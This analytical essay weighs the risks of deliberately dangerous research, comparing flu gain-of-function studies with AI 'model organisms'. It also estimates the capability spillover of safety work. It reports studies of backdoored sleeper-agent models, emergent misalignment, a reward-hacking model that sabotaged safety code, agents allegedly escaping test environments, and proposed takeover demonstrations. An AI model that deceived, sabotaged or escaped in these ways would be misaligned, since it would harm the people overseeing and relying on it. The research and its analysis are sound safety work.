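Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the cost of running one such laboratory for one year. They multiplied three quantities:

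expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × deaths if it does

American records from 2004 to 2010 list four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Several models of how an outbreak might start give a range of 5% to 60% for the chance that such an infection leads to a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives an estimated chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year of causing a pandemic.

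For the third, they noted that past flu pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's population, and they assumed that the new virus would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected. With the world population then about 7 billion, that works out to roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The paper gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a slip, because its final estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year requires a lower figure close to 20 million.

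The expected 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year is an average. At the low end of the estimate, a pandemic that kills about 17 million people starts in one laboratory-year out of 10,000. A laboratory could therefore operate for decades without causing a pandemic and still be as dangerous as Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated.

They repeated the calculation with records from one US government institute's laboratories, which had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work. For each year of full-time work by one person, that is about a 1% chance of infection, which implies between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths.

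Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The risk may be lower than they calculated because most of this research takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But their 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the accident rate look lower than it was, and some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

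### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), applied the same formula to the Erasmus laboratory and got a far smaller risk. None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, so Fouchier started from a rate of fewer than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He acknowledged assuming that airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs would lower that rate at least tenfold. Vaccination would then prevent 65% of the remaining infections, and prompt antiviral treatment 80% of the rest. With ten people in the laboratory, Fouchier expected less than one infection in a million years.

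Fouchier then lowered his estimate of the chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak. He assumed that a vaccinated and treated person would give off 100 times less virus, that quarantine would reduce the number of people exposed by another factor of 100, and that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread at most half as well among humans.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
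|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | below 1 in 1 million | 2,000 times |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% | 20,000 times |
| Chance of both per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 33 billion | about 40 million times |

Fouchier also called the assumed death toll unrealistic but gave no alternative figure. Most of the gap comes from four round numbers, 10, 100, 100 and 2, which together lower the estimated risk 200,000-fold. The remaining factor of about 200 comes from the choice of infection records and the figures for vaccines and drugs.

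Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed almost every step in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015). Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, close to their original figure. They called the factor of 10 arbitrary. They estimated from clinical data that vaccination and drugs would make an infected person five to eight times less infectious, and only if somebody noticed the infection in time.

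Their best point is that an accident can happen outside the laboratory where the work is done. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless. Even the best equipment and staff in the first laboratory can't prevent an accident in the one that receives the material. Fouchier multiplied the effects of the safeguards together as if they were independent, but one unnoticed mistake can defeat them all. If only one infection in a thousand escaped every safeguard and then had the ordinary 5% chance of spreading, that route alone would give a 0.005% chance of spread per infection, which is more than Fouchier's highest figure for all routes combined.

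Klotz (2015) objected to calculating the risk for only one laboratory. Even at Fouchier's infection rate, 30 laboratories working for ten years would together have a 0.03% chance of an infection reaching the community. Using Lipsitch and Inglesby's assumptions about the chance of spread and the death toll, the expected number of deaths over the decade would be roughly between 250 and 290,000. Klotz also thought it very unlikely that all 30 laboratories would be as careful as Fouchier's.

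Fouchier is surely right that a purpose-built laboratory is safer than the average one. But his estimate of "once in 33 billion years" is not credible, because the chance of an error in the analysis is far higher than the calculated risk. The low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range seems a more sensible basis for policy, though even that may be too high for the best laboratories.

Fouchier's reply also weakens the case for the experiment's benefits. If a virus adapted to ferrets is probably weak in people, the experiment is safer, but the changes it reveals are less useful for predicting human pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that a quarter of such strains would be dangerous to humans. The expected death toll then falls by three-quarters but is still very large, and three out of four warnings would lead health officials to focus on the wrong virus.

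### Models with a deliberate flaw

AI researchers borrowed the term "model organism" from biologists, who use fruit flies and mice to study processes that also occur in people. In AI, it means a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal by researchers at Anthropic, argued that the field had almost no strong evidence about the failures it feared most, such as a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later. A model that was good at deception would evade detection, so researchers needed models they knew were deceptive because they had made them that way. They could then study what causes deception and test whether safety methods catch it. Clear examples might also persuade companies and governments to accept costly precautions, and flaws that proved easy to remove would be reassuring.

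In one suggested experiment, researchers give a model a hidden goal and a private place to reason, and label each input as "training" or "deployment". They then train the model to be helpful and honest, change the label, and see whether the hidden goal returns. They start by giving the model a lot of help to misbehave, then gradually remove it in later experiments. The amount still needed shows roughly how far ordinary training is from producing the same failure.

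In early 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training a model on examples that provoked the behaviour could even teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the flaw better. The experiment shows that developers shouldn't count on standard safety training to remove such a flaw, though it doesn't show that one would arise by accident.

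The most influential finding came from researchers who created a bigger flaw than they intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it eight selected questions unrelated to programming, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice. The original model gave no such answers. Training on the same code had no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seemed to have learned the apparent bad intent behind the code as well as the coding habit. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment.

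Other groups soon made the effect stronger and easier to study. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. As many as 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar result in Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters. After training on risky financial advice, the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an honesty-related direction to the model's activations as it wrote raised the honesty score to 75–79%. This only partly repaired the model, since 21–24% of its answers were still misaligned.

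The effect varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before the harmful training could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. None of the training schedules they tried clearly taught the narrow task equally well while keeping the model better aligned in general. Owain Evans, who worked on the original discovery, suggests in an interview written up by Qureshi (2026) that training a model in narrow good behaviour might likewise make it behave better in general.

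This research has already changed how at least one company trains its models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks from its training also became misaligned more broadly. When researchers asked it to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced the wider misalignment, although the cheating continued. Anthropic said it had begun using the technique on its Claude models. Deliberately producing the failure revealed a fault in normal practice and an easy way to reduce it, which is a more direct benefit than any from the flu experiments.

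### Escape, imitation and scale

A flu virus multiplies in anyone it infects, so a single escape may be enough to start an outbreak. Undark cites a count of more than 2,300 laboratory-acquired infections between 1979 and 2015, across all safety levels. A small misaligned model, by contrast, does nothing until somebody runs it, and its makers can delete it. That advantage shrinks as models learn to act on their own. OpenAI's agents, which nobody had trained to be malicious, have allegedly already escaped from testing environments. Researchers who built a model organism from a similar agent would be giving bad aims to a system that might be able to escape.

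Dangerous research is easier to copy in AI than in virology. Lipsitch and Inglesby worried that somebody could recreate a dangerous virus from published methods, which stay available forever. But recreating a virus still takes a laboratory and considerable skill. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020) counted 14 institutions that worked on especially dangerous bird flu strains made transmissible between mammals, or on human pandemic strains such as the 1918 flu. In contrast, anyone with an open model, a few thousand examples and a rented graphics processor can reproduce emergent misalignment.

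The harm from copying a recipe depends on how much it adds to what people can already do. Someone who wants a malicious chatbot can already train an open model to be one, so the insecure-code recipe is of little use to them. A reliable way to hide sabotage from safety training would be more useful to an attacker, who could plant a flaw in a model that other people trust. Releasing a model trained on insecure code is therefore a small risk, but researchers working on models that hide sabotage have better reasons to withhold some details.

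The two kinds of research differ most in how bad the worst accident could be. H5N1 was already deadly, and the ferret experiments gave it the ability to spread. Researchers who make a model organism usually give bad aims to a model that cannot do much harm. If the half-billion-parameter model leaked, it might insult people and give them bad medical advice. The same training could be catastrophic if applied to a model that could already break into computer networks or do the work of an expert researcher. AI model organisms have no accident record comparable to the one covering 2,044 laboratory-years, so any estimate of their risk has to be based mainly on what the underlying model can do.

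The 2023 proposal leads towards that more dangerous kind of model. It recommends demonstrating the parts of an AI takeover separately, including a bad goal, deception and knowing when people are watching, and then combining them in one demonstration. Each part may be harmless alone, but the combined demonstration would be most convincing in a capable model under realistic conditions, where a mistake would also do the most damage.

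### Safer ways to learn the same thing

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, take a standard from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical research drawn up after the Second World War. It allows an experiment that endangers human life only if the benefits outweigh the risk and there is no safer way to get them. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that the benefits should be compared with what the same money and staff could achieve elsewhere. The chance of unexpected discoveries doesn't count in favour of the dangerous experiment, since safer research can produce them too.

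Flu researchers have many safer alternatives, such as monitoring animals, studying natural strains, improving vaccines and stockpiling drugs. Lipsitch and Inglesby found that the US government's 2014 pause in funding for risky experiments affected only 18 of more than 250 active federal projects on flu and related coronaviruses. Safer research couldn't have proved that H5N1 could spread through the air between ferrets, but it could support most of the decisions that depended on that proof.

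AI researchers can study many failures without creating them, because ordinary models already flatter users, cheat on tests and make up facts. But to test a lie detector, researchers need some models that they know are lying, and they have no ready way to identify a naturally deceptive one. Better interpretability could reduce the need to build deceptive models, but interpretability tools also have to be tested on something. The safer substitute for a dangerous model organism is therefore usually a weaker model organism.

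Weaker models may not behave like the ones researchers are worried about, which is also a drawback of studying ferret viruses that may be harmless to people. In AI, though, researchers can often keep the relevant flaw and leave out the dangerous ability. For example, they can study how a model with no internet access or hacking skill hides a silly goal, such as saying "I hate you" as often as possible. They can't do this when the failure depends on great ability, such as outwitting monitors over weeks of independent work.

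### When making the danger is defensible

The choice comes down to a comparison. Deliberate creation is worth the risk if

extra lives saved compared with the best safer research > chance of escape × chance of spread × deaths if it spreads, plus expected deaths from misuse

For flu, the answer depends almost entirely on whose risk estimates one accepts. Fouchier notes that natural flu pandemics have come about every 30 years. If each killed 17 million people, the average would be about 570,000 deaths a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate is that one laboratory would cause 2,000 expected deaths a year. To offset that, it would have to prevent about 0.4% of natural pandemic deaths each year, beyond what safer research could prevent with the same money. Their upper estimate is 1.4 million, which the laboratory couldn't offset even by preventing every natural pandemic death. With Fouchier's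 figures, almost any benefit would outweigh the risk.

The known benefits of the ferret experiments don't come close to justifying a risk near the lower estimate. They saved a month on a vaccine that turned out not to be needed, and the warning markers have not yet predicted a pandemic, though they may help with a future one. But when a single accident could kill millions of people outside the laboratory, those proposing the experiment should have to name a decision that its result would change and explain why safer research couldn't inform that decision.

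Most existing AI model organisms pass this test easily. They use models that are too weak to cause a disaster, some of their results have changed how developers work, and they can provide known examples of deception that are not available elsewhere. Researchers should still base their precautions on how capable the underlying model is, not on how alarming the flaw sounds. For example, a small model that says it wants to enslave humanity is less dangerous than a capable agent trained to conceal a few minor lies.

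A full demonstration of takeover in a leading model would be much closer to the ferret experiments. The case for it would be strongest if developers were about to release an equally capable system anyway and a convincing failure would stop them. Even then, researchers should first try a weaker model or remove the skills the demonstration doesn't need. They should also make sure an unexpectedly broad flaw, like the one in the insecure-code experiment, couldn't turn a contained test into a real takeover attempt.

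## How can the harm and benefit of an agenda be estimated?

Lipsitch and Inglesby could estimate the danger of flu experiments because laboratories had kept records of accidents. Nobody has kept such records for agendas with a knee curve. The danger of these agendas also changes as the work advances, so an estimate has to cover every stage at which the work might end, whether because money runs out, the problem proves too hard or the researchers succeed.

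### Adding up the stages

The expected value of an agenda is the sum, over all those stages, of the chance of ending there times the value of ending there:

expected value = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₙVₙ

Here pₖ is the chance that the work ends at stage k, and Vₖ is the net value of everything it has produced by then, compared with a world where nobody started. The chances add up to 100%. The values are cumulative, so the value of finishing must include any harm the intermediate products did along the way. Counting only the value of the finished result makes the agenda look better than it is.

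An invented case shows how this works. The units are arbitrary.

| Where the work ends | Chance | Net value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with little to show | 50% | −1 | −0.50 |
| Midway, with parts that AI builders can use | 30% | −3 | −0.90 |
| Late, with some safety benefit as well | 15% | −2 | −0.30 |
| At the endpoint | 5% | +40 | +2.00 |
| Total | 100% | | +0.30 |

The agenda is worth starting even though it fails 19 times out of 20 and does harm whenever it fails. But if the chance of finishing is 3% instead of 5%, and the other two percentage points go to the late stage, the total falls to −0.54. The break-even chance is about 4.3%. The total also turns negative if the endpoint is worth less than 34. Nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance of finishing a decades-long project from a 4% chance, so two careful people could agree about almost everything in this table and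 still disagree about whether to fund the work.

Forecasters probably tend to overestimate the chance of finishing. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, points out that most forecasts of whole brain emulation consider only a fraction of the technologies it depends on. Any of the others could develop slowly and hold up the rest. If a project needs ten technologies, and each has an independent 90% chance of arriving in time, the chance that all ten arrive is 35%, but a forecaster who thought of only four would put it at 66%. Even forecasters who know the field well give very wide ranges. Schons, whose figures for mouse connectomes appeared earlier, guesses that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s if work on small brains succeeds, but says it might take another 20 to 50 years.

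The estimate also depends on where the bottleneck is. In the invented case, moving ten percentage points of probability from stalling midway to stalling early would raise the total by 0.2, because a project that stalls early does less damage. A late bottleneck is worse because the project stalls after producing most of its dangerous parts. Brain emulation seems to have a late bottleneck, since scanning is well ahead of the study of how neurons change over hours and days.

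### What $100 million of brain research does to AI

Very few people have tried to put real numbers on any of this. One who has is the LessWrong writer djbinder, in the 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which estimates what a $100 million investment in emulation would do before AGI arrives. The calculation of how much this would speed up AI comes from an appendix that djbinder says Claude mostly wrote, and djbinder describes it as rough. It multiplies two shares:

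speed-up = neuroscience's share of AI progress × the investment's share of relevant neuroscience

Multiplying the central values of 3% and 7% gives 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. The low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days.

The 3% is based partly on history. djbinder sorted 20 major advances in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience. Only two, the idea of a neural network (1958) and convolutional networks for recognising images (1989), owed it a lot. Another five had a weak connection, and the remaining 13, including the Transformer, had none. Even some of the weak connections are doubtful. Temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from predicted rewards, is often linked to the brain's dopamine system, but Rich Sutton published it in 1988, nearly a decade before the best-known evidence that dopamine neurons behave that way. djbinder estimates neuroscience's contribution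 at a generous 20% over the whole history of the field, about 5% over the past 15 years and close to nothing over the past five.

Spending is also evidence of how much neuroscience contributes. The world spends roughly $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development, and $2–4 billion on basic neuroscience that bears on how brains compute. If neuroscience contributed much more than its 2% share of the money, AI companies would be missing an obvious bargain. They might be, because companies tend to neglect research that takes decades to pay off, but djbinder doubts they could be wrong by so much. The 3% is an average over many possibilities, and djbinder thinks the most likely contribution is zero.

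The 7% is less certain than it looks. It comes from comparing $100 million with $1–2 billion of relevant neuroscience a year, but the argument about spending uses $2–4 billion, and another passage uses the 2025 emulation report's figure of about $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. The speed-up would be about 0.4 days with $3 billion and 2.2 days with $0.5 billion. Both results fall within djbinder's range, but they differ by a factor of six only because people disagree about what counts as relevant neuroscience.

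The calculation also assumes that an idea from neuroscience gives AI developers something they wouldn't soon have found for themselves. If they would have, the speed-up is smaller.

### What the same money buys in safety

djbinder expects AGI to arrive before human emulation, and thinks that emulations could reduce the risk from AI only if governments then stopped further AI development long enough for somebody to build them. On this view, spending $100 million now helps by making emulations available slightly sooner during such a moratorium. AI would by then be able to redo most of the earlier research, so the saving is only about 0.3 months out of the 12 or so that the work would take.

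Those 0.3 months matter only if the moratorium collapses within them. Suppose it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and the earlier spending saves Δ months. The chance that the saving makes the difference is approximately

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

If the moratorium is very stable, h is close to zero and the emulations arrive in time anyway, while a very unstable moratorium collapses long before they are ready. The chance is greatest when h = 1/T, meaning the moratorium lasts on average as long as the emulations take to build. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, the greatest possible chance is 0.9%. A real moratorium is unlikely to have exactly that stability, so djbinder uses 0.3%.

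The rest are guesses. djbinder gives a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, a 10% chance that governments would then manage a moratorium, and a reduction in existential risk of 10 percentage points if the emulations arrive in time:

10% × 10% × 0.3% × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

This is 0.03 basis points, or three chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe.

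### When a negligible cost decides the matter

djbinder calls the speed-up "essentially negligible" and leaves it out of the comparison of costs and benefits. But the benefit is tiny too, so the speed-up can't be ignored without first comparing the two. That takes one more quantity, which is how much a year's delay of AI would lower the risk. Bringing AI forward by 0.8 days costs as much safety as the money buys if a year's delay is worth

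0.0003 percentage points ÷ (0.8/365) years ≈ 0.14 percentage points per year

If a year's delay would lower existential risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, the investment does more harm than good, even without counting the money spent.

That is not a high bar. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe need only believe that one more year of preparation would remove about a seventieth of that risk. Many people who worry about AI believe it would remove much more. In the exchange with Byrnes about connectomics, Benson-Tilsen suggested that shortening a 30-year pause to 28 years would not be worth an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years, but admitted that these might be straw-man numbers. Taken at face value, and assuming that solving alignment would remove the risk, they imply that a year of delay is worth more than a 0.05-percentage-point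 reduction in risk. That is only a lower limit, and it is below the bar.

Delay could also do more harm than good, because it might let careless developers catch up with careful ones and would postpone any help AI could give against other dangers. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) calculate from humanity's survival over the past 10,000 years that the chance of a natural extinction in the next century is at most about 1%, or 0.01 percentage points a year. This is far less than 0.14. Human-made dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, are probably much larger, so someone who expects AI to reduce them soon has a reason to value delay less.

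The threshold is lower for larger investments. djbinder estimated the benefit for three investment sizes. The other two columns assume that the speed-up is proportional to the investment.

| Investment | AI arrives earlier by | Reduction in risk | Break-even value of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.08 days | 0.015 basis points | 0.7 percentage points |
| $100 million | 0.8 days | 0.03 basis points | 0.14 percentage points |
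| $1 billion | 8 days | 0.05 basis points | 0.02 percentage points |

A hundred times as much money buys only about three times as much safety, because AI would redo most of the later research anyway. If the spillover also levelled off, large investments would look less bad than they do in the table. But a small project focused on what a later emulation effort would need most has a better case than a large general one.

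The time until AGI doesn't change how much a single payment speeds up AI. With a longer timeline, $100 million is a smaller share of all the neuroscience done before AGI, but there is also more AI progress left for neuroscience to speed up, and the two effects cancel. However, a table in the essay labels the result "per year of AI timeline". On that reading, a ten-year timeline would mean eight days of speed-up, and the bar would fall to 0.014 percentage points. If AGI is 20 years away, djbinder expects $100 million to save only 0.1 months, because other funders would do more of the work, and this lowers the bar to about 0.05. But speeding AI up would probably also do less harm, because a year added to a 20-year wait would probably do less good than a year added to a three-year wait. The estimate doesn't show whether the benefit or the harm falls faster as timelines lengthen.

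### Does the past predict a field that hasn't succeeded?

Benson-Tilsen attributes this poor record to neuroscience not having advanced far enough yet, which is also the obvious objection to the estimate. If that is right, the past rate measures how much AI gains from neuroscience that hasn't succeeded, and it may not apply to an emulation project, which tries to make neuroscience succeed.

djbinder allows for something similar. Suppose there is a 20% chance each decade that neuroscientists discover something fundamental that AI researchers lack, and that this brings AI forward by five years. The expected gain is one year per decade, so neuroscience's share of progress rises to 10%, which djbinder considers generous. With the same 7% share of funding, $100 million then brings AI forward by about 2.6 days, and the bar falls to 0.04 percentage points.

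But this still assumes that each dollar of relevant neuroscience is equally likely to lead to the breakthrough. A project that aims to reproduce a working brain should have a better chance than the average laboratory. If it were five times as likely per dollar to lead to the breakthrough, the speed-up would be about 13 days, and the bar would be below 0.01 percentage points. The benefit wouldn't rise to match, at least in djbinder's scenario, because the spillover happens before AGI and the benefit comes after it, when AI can repeat most of the work.

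The objection has limits, because researchers in any field that has contributed little can claim that its great discovery is still to come, and most of them are wrong. A low past rate is evidence that the next $100 million will also produce little of use to AI builders. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the project did well, and most of the harm from an agenda with a knee curve comes from projects that do well. An average of 0.8 days could mean that one project in a thousand makes AI arrive more than two years earlier and the rest have no effect. The average is the right figure for deciding whether to start a project, but a poor guide once the project has begun to show results.

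### How much weight should an estimate get?

Based on past results, Benson-Tilsen doubts that researchers or funders can tell a good trade from a bad one. The comparison Benson-Tilsen gives is a used-car lot, where one of the cars is probably a good deal but the buyer can't tell which. Byrnes replied that ignoring a specific argument because earlier ones failed is the same mistake as dismissing every warning of catastrophe because previous ones proved false.

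One statistical compromise is to average the estimate of an agenda's value with the record of similar agendas, giving the estimate less weight the larger its typical error. Suppose agendas of a certain kind have an average value of −0.5, in the units of the invented case, with a standard deviation of 1. One of them is estimated to be worth +0.3, and such estimates have a typical error of 2. If the values and the errors both follow bell curves, the estimate gets a weight of 1²/(1² + 2²), or 20%, and the average for its kind gets the other 80%. The best guess is then −0.34. If the typical error were only 0.5, the estimate would get a weight of 80% and the best guess would be +0.14. So Byrnes is right that a good enough argument should outweigh a bad record, and Benson-Tilsen is right that a rough one shouldn't. With errors as large as those in the $100 million calculation, the record should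 count for a great deal.

The people who make the estimates usually want to do the research, which makes the errors worse. Byrnes describes researchers who find that alignment requires some result and publish it, without noticing that building AGI requires it too. Byrnes thinks most of them are sincere. Disclosing conflicts of interest wouldn't help much with sincere mistakes, but measurements might.

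### Safety tests that measure capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. If someone estimating an agenda's expected value mistakes a gain in capability for a gain in safety, they will count it as a benefit when it may be a harm.

They began by running 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between models, and they used it as each model's capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and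 −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions | 77.7% |
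| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so TruthfulQA tracks general capability more closely than a typical capability benchmark tracks another. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

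Small choices in how researchers score a test can produce the problem. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One popular measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds a penalty for uncertainty to the penalty for poor calibration. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, while another is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the uncertainty penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for the stronger, so the stronger model looks much better calibrated than the weaker one.

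The negative correlations are just as important. More capable models flattered users more and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. An agenda that makes models more capable can therefore improve several safety scores and still increase the overall danger.

Ren and colleagues draw some conclusions that their data don't fully support. They argue that researchers should leave alone any safety problem that improves as models grow. That makes sense if the improvement continues, but the strongest systems may behave differently from the 2024 models in the study, and some alignment researchers expect a model's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. They also treat GPQA and QuALITY as evidence that scalable oversight is mostly capability research. A model's score on these hard questions measures its capability, but researchers can also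 use the questions to test how well people supervise a model that has more knowledge than they have. The correlation between scores and general capability doesn't measure the quality of that supervision.

The method also evaluates benchmarks rather than research projects. A technique could make a particular model more truthful without making it more capable, even though the two usually rise together across models. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. They did not cover interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

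### Reporting both effects together

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. Similarly, researchers who develop a new technique can test the same model before and after applying it and report the changes in both safety and capability. Prasad and colleagues did this in their hallucination experiment, and Chen and colleagues did it for their automated alignment methods, though with a fairly coarse check of general ability.

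Two such numbers would show whether a technique had made one model safer without making it more capable, but they wouldn't show the spillover to other developers' work. In the hallucination experiment, for example, the trained model was no more capable, but its method of calculating rewards takes little computing power and could still help other developers. A useful report would therefore also estimate how much the technique could help a developer who cared only about capability. Researchers could sometimes measure this directly by applying the same method to an ordinary benchmark and recording how much computing power it saved. If the technique might be dangerous, they could test it on a small model and keep the details private.

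When effects are too distant to measure, a written assessment may be the best available option. Critch and Krueger assessed 29 directions in AI research, including transparency, learning people's preferences, and shutting systems down safely. For each, they described how it might help humanity survive and added a short section on its possible side effects. They included directions that could do harm, because leaving those out would have produced "a very empty document". They also quoted a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues that peer reviewers should require computer scientists to discuss the likely harms of their work. Hecht's group compared computer scientists' habit of leaving out harms to doctors writing only about the benefits of a treatment.

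Critch and Krueger say that their method is very far from mature, and that the side effects they list are things that might happen rather than forecasts. Without probabilities, nobody can add the side effects up or check later whether the assessment was right. The list is still a good start to the stage-by-stage calculation, because it identifies harms that a formula would omit. Researchers could then estimate a rough probability for each harm and the stage at which they expect it, and publish these forecasts before starting work. Most of the forecasts would be poor at first. But after some years funders could compare how often safety research had helped AI builders with what the researchers had predicted, which would be better evidence than any djbinder had.

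## Does it matter if others would have made the same discovery anyway?

Researchers accused of speeding up AI often answer that somebody else would soon have made the same discovery. If so, they are responsible only for the head start. What counts is counterfactual acceleration, meaning how much earlier a technology arrives because of a piece of research, compared with a world without it. Roughly,

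time by which AI arrives early = share of progress lost without the idea × head start

Suppose AI research would go 2% slower without a certain idea, and a safety team publishes it 18 months before anyone else would have found it. AGI then arrives about 11 days early. If the idea makes chatbots more pleasant but doesn't help anybody build the next model, the date doesn't change, because research would have gone just as fast without it. If no further progress were possible without the idea, AGI would arrive the full 18 months early.

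Carlsmith relies more on the size of the industry. Companies put so much into making AI more capable that safety researchers can add relatively little to that progress, so a meaningful safety benefit should easily outweigh the harm. Carlsmith therefore doubts that people working on safety should hold back much for fear of advancing capabilities, and would often speed up AI applications that are especially useful for safety, above all those that overlap little with general capabilities research.

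*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45. Under this model, if the spillover from safety research amounts to 1% more labour, software progress speeds up by about 0.55%, so a decade of progress arrives about 20 days sooner.

But a small team can have an idea that nobody else would have had for years, and a company of thousands may only do what its rivals would have done a month later. Counting researchers also ignores how much their contributions differ. If a field's best people produce most of its important ideas, and many of them care about safety, safety researchers could account for far more of AI's progress than you'd expect from their numbers.

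The effects of an early result can also outlast the head start. If the result attracts money and people to AI, they will still be there after rivals have caught up, and will lead to other discoveries sooner.

Small contributions add up. If a hundred people each speed up AI by 0.3%, together they speed it up by about 30%, though each can truthfully say that their own share hardly matters. That doesn't make them all wrong to go ahead, since their benefits add up too. But each has to show that the benefit is larger than the harm, not just that the harm is small.

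### Training on human ratings

The best historical test is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings. Alignment researchers did much to develop it, and it then helped turn language models into a mass-market product. People compare two of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices:

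chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers that score well.

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) recounts the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. In the project's best-known demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI finished a first version for language models in 2019, and other staff later adapted the method for the company's products. In early 2022, OpenAI reported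 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT came out that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

Christiano still thought in 2023 that the work had done more good than harm. He argued that researchers had to try the simple solution to find out where it failed, and that more ambitious methods, such as debate between AI systems, use many of the same parts. He also thought that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, and that companies would have adopted it once it was. Avoiding RLHF to slow AI down seemed to him like opposing a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn people against taxation. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and had brought powerful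 AI perhaps a few days closer.

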